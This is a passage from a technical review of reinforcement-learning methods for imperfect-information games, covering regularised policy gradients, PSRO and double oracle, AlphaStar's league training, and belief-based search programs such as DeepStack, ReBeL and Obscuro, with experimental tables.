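In Kuhn and Leduc poker, NashPG, R-NaD and MMD all had high exploitability at both ends of the range of regularisation strengths tested, and the lowest exploitability in the middle. With too little regularisation, noise disrupted learning. Too much left MMD far from a Nash equilibrium but only slowed down NashPG and R-NaD, which use moving references. A regularisation strength of 0.2 worked well for all three methods and was used in the remaining experiments.

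The table shows NashPG's average winnings against each rival in three large games, over five training runs. A dash marks a lead too small to tell from chance.

| Opponent | Liar's Dice | Two-player no-limit hold'em | Battleship |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | – | +0.111 | – |
| Neural fictitious self-play | +0.119 | +0.163 | +0.174 |
| PSRO | +0.153 | +0.149 | +0.092 |
| R-NaD | +0.163 | +0.104 | +0.107 |

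(PSRO, or policy-space response oracles, keeps a growing population of policies and trains each new one to beat a mixture of the others.)

To find out why R-NaD did worse, Yu and colleagues replaced its update rule with PPO but kept its changed rewards and moving reference. This sometimes worsened results in the smallest games but greatly improved them in the larger ones, closing most of the gap to NashPG. R-NaD's weakness in large games therefore came mainly from its update rule rather than its regularisation.

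**Moving-average magnets.** Maidment and colleagues update the magnet continuously. After each training update, the magnet's network parameters move a small step τ toward the current ones:

magnet ← (1 − τ) × magnet + τ × current

With τ at 0.001, the magnet reflects roughly the last thousand updates. As the policy drops a bad action, the magnet gradually drops it too, so the pull stays strong without pushing the policy back toward bad actions. If the policy cycles among good actions, the magnet averages over the cycle and pulls the policy toward a mixture of them.

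The table gives the average exploitability of this method and of PPO with an annealed entropy bonus in small games. Some of the games have an added option to forfeit, and in others the player has to walk four or five steps to make each move. Each method had the same tuning budget, with 700 settings tried, and the best setting then ran with 24 random seeds.

| Game | Bonus, straight-line annealing | Bonus, power-law annealing | Moving-average magnet |
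|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Kuhn poker with forfeits | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Kuhn poker with walking | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| Goofspiel with walking | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.105 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.249 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors with walking | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.179 |

The last column gives the magnet's own exploitability, which was often lower than the current policy's. The method's advantage was largest in games where most moves are bad. In plain biased rock-paper-scissors, which has no bad moves, the methods did not differ significantly. The underlying games are all small, so it's an open question how much the method would help in a game like Stratego.

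### Seven algorithms on five games

MMD's success led Rudolph and colleagues to ask whether ordinary policy-gradient methods could also do well in these games. Like MMD, PPO maximises expected payoff, has an entropy bonus and limits the size of each update, yet it usually appeared as a weak baseline in earlier papers. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that researchers had run it with settings meant for single-player problems, where a large entropy bonus is rarely useful.

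To test this, they trained seven algorithms on the five games of their exp-a-spiel program.

- Three were generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, MMD, and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that trains its policy and value networks in separate phases.
- The others were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD.

The study tested 50 random settings for each pair of algorithm and game, with three seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. It then reran the five best settings for each pair with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs, so that a lucky first score wouldn't count. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps, and every algorithm used networks of the same size. The whole study took more than 345,000 CPU hours.

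The three policy-gradient methods did best, with roughly equal results. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did well only occasionally, in ordinary Dark Hex, and ESCHER was not competitive in any game.

The entropy coefficient strongly affected performance. On average, the policy-gradient methods did best with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven widely used software libraries set the default between 0 and 0.01, so PPO with default settings would have had far too little randomness. The high-entropy Hanabi results from Forkel and colleagues suggest that the usual defaults are also too low for some cooperative games.

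PSRO's poor results could have come from training each new policy too briefly, so Rudolph and colleagues repeated its search with 20 times as many games per policy. PSRO did worse. In the four board games, the exploitability cutoff for the best tenth of settings rose from about 0.72 to 0.80 in the original search to between 0.88 and 0.97 with longer training. The median setting scored 1, the worst possible, in all four. Training each policy for longer leaves room for fewer policies within 10 million steps, which may explain the decline.

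In their ICLR 2026 paper, Rudolph and colleagues are cautious about what their results prove. Four of the five games are similar. They tested only one algorithm from each of the older families, although there are dozens of variants, especially of PSRO. Better settings may exist outside the ranges they searched. All the algorithms seemed to keep improving after 10 million steps, so the ranking might change with longer training.

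### Was epsilon-greedy to blame?

The study also compares exploration methods, but not in isolation. The neural fictitious self-play and PSRO entries used DQN learners with epsilon-greedy exploration, while the policy-gradient entries used entropy bonuses. Epsilon started at 0.06 by default and shrank to 0.001. The two groups also differ in how they learn, what they store and whether they average over past policies. Rudolph and colleagues varied epsilon only together with the other settings, so we can't tell from their results how much the exploration rule contributed.

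Two other results suggest that exploration wasn't the main problem. The first comes from exact, table-based solvers on the four board games. These solvers visit every position, so exploration plays no part. After 512 rounds in abrupt Dark Hex, exact fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.19, while a modern form of counterfactual regret minimization was at 0.001. Fictitious play is slow in some of these games even with perfect best responses. In the second, the NashPG experiment, Yu and colleagues trained the best responses of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO with PPO instead of DQN. Both still lost to NashPG in all three large games.

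No published study seems to have replaced epsilon-greedy with an entropy bonus in a game with hidden information while keeping the learner and everything else the same. The evidence supports choosing a well-tuned policy-gradient method over these older ones, but without such a study we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better exploration.

### Noise from staying random

In 2026, Fan and Farina identified another way that lasting randomness makes learning harder. Policy-gradient methods learn from advantages. An action's advantage is how much more it earns than the policy's average at that point. PPO usually estimates it with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up prediction errors along the rest of the game. Each error is the reward plus the value of the next position, minus the value of the current one.

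In matching pennies, suppose player 1 chooses heads and player 2 then chooses heads or tails with equal probability. The true advantage of heads is zero, but GAE can credit player 1's choice with +1 when player 2's coin matches and −1 when it doesn't. Even a perfect value network doesn't remove this noise, because it comes from player 2's random choice. Estimating the advantage to within 0.1 takes about 100 games.

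Because players at equilibrium keep mixing, this noise never fades, as it would for a learner without an opponent.

Fan and Farina's remedy, Q-boosting, uses a network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action with all the hidden information in view. Each surprise becomes

reward + V(next position) − Q(current position, action taken)

where V is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The estimated advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s) plus the later surprises, which count for less the further ahead they are. In matching pennies with an exact network, player 2's choice of heads is worth exactly +1 to player 1, so there is no surprise when the +1 arrives. The estimated advantage is zero in every game.

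With an imperfect network, Q-boosting replaces the noise with the network's errors. Fan and Farina proved that it is still better than GAE with a perfect value network if the Q-network is accurate enough. The method adds up the values of all legal actions, which takes a lot of computation when there are thousands. For dou dizhu, Fan and Farina therefore broke each play into smaller choices with at most 35 options instead of 27,472.

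They built this into PPO and called it variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO). Its policy objective still penalises divergence from the uniform policy, which acts as an entropy bonus. In Liar's Dice and the abrupt versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of any of four tuned policy-gradient baselines, and it used about 5% more computation. Those baselines did better than the runs of Rudolph and colleagues.

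In dou dizhu, VRPO overtook PerfectDou after about 40% as many training steps and finished ahead by 0.152 points per game. It learned only from the final results, whereas PerfectDou also used a hand-designed training signal. VRPO also narrowly beat Slumbot in no-limit hold'em without search or preset raise sizes, but Fan and Farina do not call the win decisive. Like PPO, VRPO has not been proven to converge when neural networks represent the policy.

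### Long games with rare rewards

An entropy bonus randomises each move separately, so it does little to help a learner that has to make a long series of correct moves before it sees any reward. Until an attempt succeeds, all moves seem equally good and the bonus keeps the policy close to uniformly random, so it explores no better than an epsilon-greedy player with epsilon at 1. Once the learner finds the right sequence, a strong bonus makes it deviate from that sequence. A policy that makes the right move 95% of the time completes a 20-move sequence only 36% of the time.

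In the walking version of rock-paper-scissors, even at a distance of four steps, Maidment and colleagues' learner made no progress for about 7 million training steps with straight-line annealing. With the moving-average magnet, it solved the walking by 2 million. In the grid versions of Kuhn poker and Goofspiel, at distances of 10 and 20 steps, Lanier and colleagues found that learners using either kind of regularisation stalled unless they also started some training from stored positions.

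## Training against a population of opponents

Epsilon-greedy and entropy bonuses explore one move at a time. A designer can also explore whole strategies by storing a set of policies, called a population, and drawing one as the opponent at the start of each training game. That policy plays the whole game, so the learner faces a long sequence of unusual moves whenever the opponent drawn plays one.

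Suppose an attack takes three raises in a row, each against the greedy choice. With epsilon at 0.06 and three actions, an epsilon-greedy opponent makes all three raises in 8 games out of a million. If one member of the population always makes them and the learner meets it in 4% of games, the learner faces the attack in 40,000 games out of a million, which is plenty of practice at defending. This requires that some member has already learned the attack.

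### Double oracle and PSRO

The double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, builds a population one best response at a time. (An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response.)

1. Give each player one starting policy.
2. Work out what every policy of player 1 earns against every policy of player 2, and put the results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player's only move is to pick a policy. Compute its Nash equilibrium, which gives each player a mixture of policies.
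4. For each player, find a best response in the full game to the other player's mixture.
5. Add the best responses to the population and return to step 2. Stop when neither of them earns more than the current mixture does.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting from rock, the loop takes three rounds.

| Round | Population | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response | Exploitability |
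|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

A learner that trained only against the newest policy would go from scissors back to rock and keep cycling. In the double-scissors version, the loop finds the same policies in the same order, and solving the table in round 3 gives the correct 40–40–20 mix. Each policy in the population can be fully predictable, like the greedy policy of an epsilon-greedy learner, because the strategic randomness comes from drawing a policy at the start of each game.

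*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a deep learning method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which estimates the table by playing games and finds the best responses by reinforcement learning. As with an exploiter, any single-player learning method works, because the opponents stay fixed while a best response trains.

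Choosing one policy for a whole game makes it hard to get the action probabilities right late in the game. In Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), but then it levelled off and NFSP's ended lower. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because NFSP learns its average policy separately at each information state. PSRO won more than NFSP against fixed opponents, including one that moves at random.

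### How the mixture decides what the learner finds

Step 3 can use mixtures other than a Nash equilibrium. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives a simple form of self-play, and weighting all past policies equally gives fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues also tried mixtures that give every policy a minimum share, because they were concerned that a best response to an exact equilibrium learns nothing about situations that no equilibrium policy reaches. The minimum share is γ divided by the number of policies, so with γ = 0.4 and ten policies, the learner meets each one in at least 4% of its games. In Leduc poker, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability of the values they tried.

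*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2022) uses a small game to show that the mixture affects how soon the learner finds a good strategy. The table shows player 1's winnings.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Player 1 plays B | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Player 1 plays C | 3 | −2 | 0 |

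At equilibrium both players choose B, which never loses. Double oracle and fictitious play both start with A and add C, the best response to it. Double oracle then puts all its weight on C, because C beats A, and the best response to C is B. Fictitious play puts half its weight on A and half on C. Against that mixture, C earns 1.5 and B earns only 1.05, so the best response is still C and the population doesn't grow. In the next round C has two thirds of the weight, B earns 1.37 and C earns 1, so fictitious play adds B. In a large game, each round that adds nothing would take a full reinforcement learning run.

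The same game shows how easy it is to misjudge these methods. When both populations consist of A and C, double oracle's mixture has an exploitability of 2 and fictitious play's has 1.5. Fictitious play's exploitability then drops to 1.37 in a round where it finds no new policy. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring every population with the same mixing rule. They found that earlier studies, and the published code in OpenSpiel, had scored each method with its own rule. In Leduc poker, the method that gives every policy a minimum share seemed far ahead of double oracle when each was scored with its own rule, but its lead was small under a common rule.

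When researchers can't compute exact best responses, they often pool the policies from all their runs and measure the most that any of them can win against the policy under test. Wang and colleagues checked this method in a game where they could compute exploitability exactly. Fictitious play looked less exploitable than the competing methods when measured against the pool, but it was actually more exploitable. A pool can miss weaknesses because it contains only the attacks that some run has found.

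### The AlphaStar league

The best-known example of training against a population is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). Two players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map that each can only partly see. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

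The league held frozen copies of every learner's earlier versions and had three kinds of learner.

- **Main agents** were the players DeepMind meant to use. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% went to past opponents they could no longer beat and to past exploiters.
- **Main exploiters** trained mostly against the current main agents, looking for weaknesses. Once one beat all the main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league stored a copy and reset the learner.
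- **League exploiters** trained against the whole league, looking for strategies that no member could beat.

Training used three main agents, one for each of the game's races, along with three main exploiters and six league exploiters. It took 44 days and produced almost 900 stored players.

Fictitious play would waste many games on opponents the learner always beats. The league instead used prioritised fictitious self-play, which draws an opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the learner's win rate against that opponent and p sets how strongly the draw favors harder opponents. With p = 2 and three opponents that the learner beats 100%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0, 0.25 and 0.64. The learner never meets the first and plays 28% of its games against the second and 72% against the third.

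Vinyals and colleagues didn't expect this system to discover StarCraft's strategies by itself. A player that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it uses them badly. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. So the researchers trained a policy to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. Every learner started from this policy and was penalized for straying from it. In some games, learners also earned extra reward for following a build order (the sequence of buildings and units a player makes) taken from a human game.

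The effect of each part was measured in a simplified setting with one map, one pairing of races and only main agents. The ratings are in Elo points, on a scale where the game's easiest built-in bot scores 418 and its "Elite" bot scores 603.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
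| Same, with a penalty for straying from it | 1,400 |
| Same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Without human games, the learner stayed weaker than the easiest bot. The two additions that kept human strategies in use during training added 520 points, so a good starting point alone was not enough.

A second comparison varied the opponents while keeping all three uses of human games. The last column shows the learner's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

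| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Playing against past opponents hardly changed the rating but stopped the learner from forgetting how to beat old strategies. Exploiters had a larger effect on the main agents' rating. Adding main exploiters raised it from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The exploiters also tried new combinations of units much faster than the main agents did. But they started from the imitation policy, and main exploiters went back to it at every reset, so their exploration drew on human games too.

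Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, point out that AlphaStar lost easily to some uncommon strategies in its games against people, such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack with defensive towers. When they rebuilt the AlphaStar league, its exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses, perhaps because free exploration rarely finds a winning plan against a strong opponent.

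The ROA-Star system gives many exploiters a human build order to follow. Some get build orders that the main agent already wins with, so they can refine the details, and others get build orders that the main agent executes badly. After ten days on equal hardware, ROA-Star's main agent won at least 44% of its games against every stored player in both leagues, while the rebuilt AlphaStar's worst win rate was 1%. ROA-Star also has a network that predicts the opponent's strategy, so the exploiters don't account for the whole difference. In 20-game matches against three professional players, ROA-Star won 12–8 once and tied 10–10 twice.

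### Tactics that every member misses

AlphaStar needed human games because a population doesn't change how an individual learner explores. Reinforcement learning still has to find each new member, which is a best response, and it often explores with epsilon-greedy. A population supplies the opponents' unusual moves, so the learner no longer has to wait for both players to deviate in the same game, but it still has to make its own unusual moves by chance.

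Suppose 10 million training games are split equally among 20 best responses, with epsilon at 0.06 and three actions. One tactic takes four moves that the learner doesn't yet rate as best, and it brings no reward until the end. Each best response gets 500,000 games and is expected to complete the tactic 0.08 times. The expected total for the population is 1.6, the same as for a single learner over 10 million games. Even if one member finds the tactic, a single success isn't enough to learn from, and the next member usually starts from scratch.

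The payoff table can't show what is missing, because it compares only policies already in the population. If every new learner misses the tactic, the best responses stop improving the payoff and the loop seems to have reached an equilibrium. Double oracle's guarantee of reaching an equilibrium assumes exact best responses. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that PSRO's reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and may not find a good best response, especially in complex tasks.

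PSRO used DQN to compute its best responses in the 7,000-run comparison, so missed tactics could be one reason PSRO did badly. Slow convergence could be another.

### Slow convergence with exact best responses

Exact fictitious play was slow in abrupt Dark Hex even though it involved no exploration. Rudolph and colleagues found that it was also slow in two of their other three board games. The table gives exploitability after 512 passes through each game, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. CFR+ is a version of counterfactual regret minimization that resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that did badly early on can quickly be used again.

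| Game | Fictitious play | Original CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |

Fictitious play keeps up only in ordinary Dark Hex, where the first player can force a win without randomizing. In the other games, it has to reach the right mixture by averaging, and each new policy changes the average less than the one before, with the 500th best response changing it by only 0.2%. A deep learning version would need a separate reinforcement learning run for each of the 512 best responses, unless it shortened the runs as neural fictitious self-play does.

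Double oracle can give a new policy whatever weight is appropriate, so it often needs far fewer rounds. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note that in practice it usually reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games, but they also prove that it can be extremely slow.

In one of their examples, two players each secretly pick a number. The bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. At the only equilibrium, both players pick the highest number allowed. If the highest number in the population is 500, the best response is at most 501, because 501 wins 2 points against 500 and anything higher wins only 1. The highest number in the population therefore rises by at most one each round.

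The players can choose their numbers in binary, one digit per move, without seeing each other's digits. The game is then small, because the number of states grows only in proportion to the number of moves. But with 20 moves each, there are about a million possible numbers, and a program that starts from two random numbers needs at least 350,000 rounds on average, even though every best response is exact.

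This result doesn't depend on how the program breaks ties, because no ties occur. For tree-structured games such as poker, Zhang and Sandholm's examples require the program to break ties in the worst possible way. Whether double oracle can be this slow in such games without worst-case tie-breaking is an open question. One of their tree examples also stops working if the program adds a best response only when the response gains more than some minimum.

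### Later variants

Researchers have changed almost every step of the loop since 2017.

- **Extensive-form double oracle** mixes the population's policies separately at each information state instead of once per game. Two policies that differ at ten information states then give 1,024 possible combinations. The number of rounds this method needs is at most polynomial in the size of the game, which rules out the exponential slowdown.
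- **Pipeline PSRO** trains several best responses at the same time, each against the ones below it in a hierarchy. In 2020 it beat the existing programs for Barrage Stratego, a version of the game with fewer pieces.
- **Anytime PSRO** addresses the fact that double oracle's mixture can become more exploitable from one round to the next. It chooses the mixture that does best against any opponent policy, including those outside the population.
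- **Self-play PSRO** also adds a randomized policy each round, so the population doesn't have to build all its randomness out of predictable members.
- **Diversity methods** push new members to differ from old ones. One of them, rectified Nash, trains each policy only against opponents that it beats or ties with, which encourages specialists.
- **Mixed-Oracles**, from Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, trains each new policy against only the opponent's newest one and reuses what earlier rounds learned about the rest. It needed far less simulated play than PSRO and found equally good or better solutions.

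Most of these variants improve the mixture or reduce the compute needed for training. Diversity methods change what a new member learns, but they don't make a long unrewarded sequence of moves easier to carry out. That requires better exploration within each best response, for example with stored starting positions or human games.

The published tests also give only weak evidence about performance in large games. Rudolph and colleagues list ten later variants of double oracle and PSRO, nine of which were tested in Leduc poker. The largest listed game in which exact exploitability was reported for any of these variants has 24,576 information states, compared with 27 million in abrupt Dark Hex.

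Some recent programs train without a population. Straka and colleagues report that an earlier Generals.io program used a population, expert games and extra rewards, and reached the top 25 on the ladder. Their own superhuman program trains only against its current self. Ataraxos also reached superhuman play in Stratego with a single policy-gradient learner.

### When a population is worth its cost

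A population helps an agent find and keep replies to specific weaknesses. An exploiter measures a flaw and provides training games against it, and a stored copy of the exploiter keeps those games available after current opponents have dropped the attack. This helps prevent a defender from forgetting how to call a bluff. Part of the benefit requires no additional learners. In the AlphaStar comparison, playing half the games against stored past versions raised the lowest win rate from 46% to 71%.

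Populations can also help when the players' interests aren't strictly opposed. Lanctot and colleagues tested pairs of policies in laser tag, a grid game in which players score by hitting each other with a beam. On the largest map, two independent learners from the same run scored 20.2 points between them, but two from separate runs scored 5.7 because each had adapted to the habits of one particular opponent. Policies from a parallel version of PSRO, which trained against mixtures of opponents, scored 18.7 when paired within a run and 15.9 when paired across runs.

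PSRO's guarantees don't extend beyond two-player zero-sum games (*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, 2019). The payoff table also grows quickly with the number of players. With 20 policies per player, it has 400 entries for two players and 64 million for six. The parallel version avoids the table by estimating each mixture's weights during play, which makes it less accurate.

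Filling in the table takes many games, even with two players. Going from 20 to 21 policies per player adds 41 pairings, and at 1,000 games each that is 41,000 games before the next best response starts training. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies this simulation as PSRO's main use of computation. A full league needs far more computation. AlphaStar ran 16,000 games at once for each of its 12 learners.

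However, PSRO needs little new code. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) uses it instead of neural fictitious self-play because it can run on top of existing reinforcement learning software. A designer with a well-tuned learner can therefore add past opponents first, then a single exploiter, and build a full population only if the exploiter keeps finding new weaknesses.

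## Search during training and play

A program that searches chooses its next move during the game by trying each legal move from the current position and estimating what would follow, instead of taking the move directly from a trained network. With 25 legal moves and epsilon at 0.01, an epsilon-greedy learner tries each non-greedy move on average once in 2,500 visits to the position. A search program with time for 1,000 playouts (simulated continuations of the game) can give each of the 25 moves 40 playouts, however rarely its policy would choose that move.

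Combining search with a learned value function is as old as self-play. Schmid notes that Samuel's checkers program did this, and that programs using the same combination later beat the best humans at Go. Until recently, the approach worked only in games without hidden information.

### Why chess-style search fails

A chess program looks a few moves ahead and uses the estimated values of the positions it finds there. With hidden cards, a position's value also depends on which hands the players would have played that way. In Kuhn poker, one equilibrium policy for player 1 checks every hand. After a check, all three cards are then equally likely, and the position is worth −1/18 of a chip to player 1. Another equilibrium policy bets every king and a third of jacks. A check then means a jack 40% of the time and a queen 60%, and the position is worth −0.6 chips. The betting is the same in both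 cases, so a network that took only the betting as input would have to give both positions the same value.

A program also goes wrong if it trusts its guess about the opponent's earlier moves. In the double-scissors version of rock-paper-scissors, with player 1 throwing first in secret, player 2's program might make a small rounding error and calculate player 1's policy as 40.1% rock, 40% paper and 19.9% scissors. The best reply to that policy is to throw paper every time. An opponent who knows how the program works can then throw scissors and win two points a game. Brown and colleagues call this unsafe search and point out that every earlier competitive program for games with hidden information relied on it at least in part.

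### Searching over beliefs

The standard fix is to include the players' beliefs in the position. Brown and colleagues explain this with a game in which each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On their turn, a player announces how often they would fold, call and raise with each of the 52 cards, and the referee picks a move at random using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Both players can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card being in either hand.

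The two games are strategically the same, provided the players know each other's policies. But in the second, neither player sees anything the other can't, so a program can search it much as it would search chess. A position, called a public belief state, consists of the public events plus 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. A move is a set of 156 probabilities.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) works out the same thing for three-card poker, where the public belief state after a check is the word "check" and two distributions over the cards. For the Kuhn policy that bets every king and one jack in three, they are:

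| | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Given these numbers as input, a value network has a single correct answer to learn.

### DeepStack and Libratus

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program for two-player no-limit hold'em that never stores a complete strategy. During a hand, the program keeps one list of the probabilities of each hand it could hold, given its own earlier moves. A second list gives, for each hand the opponent could hold, a limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with it.

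1. It builds a tree of the next few moves from the current public cards and bets.
2. It runs counterfactual regret minimization on the tree, looking for a strategy that keeps every opposing hand within its limit. Where the tree stops, a network estimates the value of every hand, given the beliefs in that pass of the calculation.
3. It draws its move from the resulting probabilities and throws the strategy away.
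4. It updates its own list by Bayes' rule and replaces the opponent's limits with the newly calculated values.

The opponent's moves change neither list, so DeepStack never has to guess what an unusual bet implies about the opponent's cards, the step where unsafe search makes its errors.

DeepStack looks four actions ahead, which cuts the problem from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. Considering only a few bet sizes cuts it further to about 10^7, which one graphics card can solve in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues proved that exploitability shrinks as the network gets more accurate and the calculation runs longer, but the proof does not hold when bet sizes are restricted. DeepStack beat professional poker players in a study of 44,000 hands.

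Moravčík and colleagues trained DeepStack's network on solved poker situations instead of self-play. They randomly generated 10 million situations after the fourth public card and 1 million after the third, then solved them to produce the training targets. Because the situations did not come from a policy's play, the usual exploration problem did not arise.

Libratus, which beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, started from a stored strategy for a simplified version of hold'em. According to Carnegie Mellon University, when an opponent bet an amount that the simplified game left out, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that bet included. Another part of the program analysed opponents' bet sizes to find possible holes in the stored strategy, so the human players in effect did some of the exploring.

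### How ReBeL explores

ReBeL, the program of Brown and colleagues, uses search during training as well as in play. One training game runs as follows.

1. Start from the public belief state at the beginning of the game and build a tree to a fixed depth. In poker, the tree ends with the current betting round.
2. Solve the tree by many passes of counterfactual regret minimization. On each pass, the value network rates the positions at the bottom, using the beliefs that the current policies imply.
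3. Store the calculated values of the starting position as a training example for the value network.
4. Pick one of the passes at random and follow its policies down to a position at the bottom of the tree. On the way, one randomly chosen player makes a uniformly random move with probability 25% at each decision.
5. Start again from that position, until the game ends.

ReBeL's 25% exploration rate is far above the 1% that DouZero used and the 6% with which neural fictitious self-play started. ReBeL can tolerate this rate because the random moves only decide which position it searches next. It computes the beliefs at that position from the solver's policies without the noise, so exploration doesn't make them less precise, as it does for Hanabi players who watch each other's epsilon-greedy moves. The training values come from solving the tree, not from the result of a game that includes random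 moves.

Search also lowers the number of deviations needed. An epsilon-greedy learner may need a deviation from each player to find the right reply to an unusual raise. ReBeL needs only the deviation that makes the raise, because its solver evaluates every reply, so it is enough for one player at a time to explore. Brown and colleagues note that the method stays correct if both players make random moves, but then wastes effort on positions that matter to neither player.

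"Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games" also tested a value network trained on randomly generated beliefs, using a shortened hold'em in which betting starts after the fourth public card. That network failed to learn anything useful, while one trained by self-play with added noise became about as hard to exploit as a strategy from 125 passes of counterfactual regret minimization over the whole game. DeepStack had succeeded with random situations, but it grouped similar hands and used hand-written sampling rules that favored realistic situations.

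During play, ReBeL turns off the random moves but still picks a random pass of the solver and plays that pass's policy. In double-scissors, one pass's policy might be to always throw rock. This is safe as long as ReBeL picks such a pass 40% of the time, because the opponent can't know which pass it picked.

ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a top professional, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. Generating the training data for full hold'em took 90 machines with eight graphics cards each.

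### Where the method runs out

ReBeL's networks take in a probability for every hand each player could hold. Hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands, so the beliefs for two players take up 2,652 numbers. In Stratego, a player can arrange the 40 pieces in more than 10^33 ways, too many for any computer to list. Brown and colleagues name this input size as the method's main limitation.

Search becomes harder when it must account for several levels of what players know about each other's knowledge. A program that searches over public beliefs has to include every position consistent with common knowledge, even those that one player has privately ruled out. Two-player hold'em has about 1.6 million combinations of hands. In fog-of-war chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to, the number of possible positions can reach 10^18.

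Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, got around this with Obscuro, a fog-of-war chess program. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, usually no more than a million, and samples at most a few hundred for each move. It builds a tree from the sample, leaving out a position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled the position out. It then alternates between solving the tree and extending it until time runs out.

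The tree search needs its own exploration, because a move that looks bad may turn out to be good when searched more deeply. Obscuro gives every move of one player some probability while the other player follows the current solution, and the two swap roles each round. Over 10,000 games, this method scored 53.3% against a version in which both players explored.

Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16–4 and won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength. It runs on ordinary consumer hardware. Doubling its thinking time helps less as the time per move grows. With twice as long per move, it scored 56.4% against a version given a sixteenth of a second and 52.3% against a version given eight seconds.

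Obscuro uses no self-play training. It evaluates the positions at the bottom of its search tree with Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, as if both players could see the whole board. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish with a crude count of material and visible squares, the full program scored 81.9% against the weakened version. But the weakened version still scored 55.0% against the previous best program, so better search made up for the poor evaluation. The method has no general guarantee of soundness, and most games have no engine comparable to Stockfish.

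### Ataraxos: exploration in training

Ataraxos, a Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues, learns its evaluation from self-play and searches without listing every possible arrangement of the hidden pieces. It combines a policy–value network, which proposes moves and predicts results, with a network that predicts the hidden pieces. A separate network arranges the pieces before the game.

Ataraxos uses no epsilon in training. It draws its layouts and moves directly from its networks, so its exploration depends on how random their choices remain. The move network's training objective includes a pull toward a simple random policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's moves. Picking evenly among all moves would favor the Scouts, which can cross the board in one turn. This pull's weight starts at 0.05, falls to about 0.006 after 1,000 rounds of training, and ends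 near 0.002 after roughly 42,000. The learning rate stays at its highest value for about the first 2,300 rounds and then drops to a twentieth of that.

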